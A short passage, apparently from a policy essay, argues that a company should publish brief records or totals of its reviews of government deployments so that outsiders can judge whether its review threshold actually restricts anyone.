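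The company could publish a short entry for each review, after a delay if necessary, giving the type of agency, the approximate number of people covered and the decision. Even totals would be useful. If a company had reviewed 50 government deployments and refused none, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that its threshold restricted anyone.
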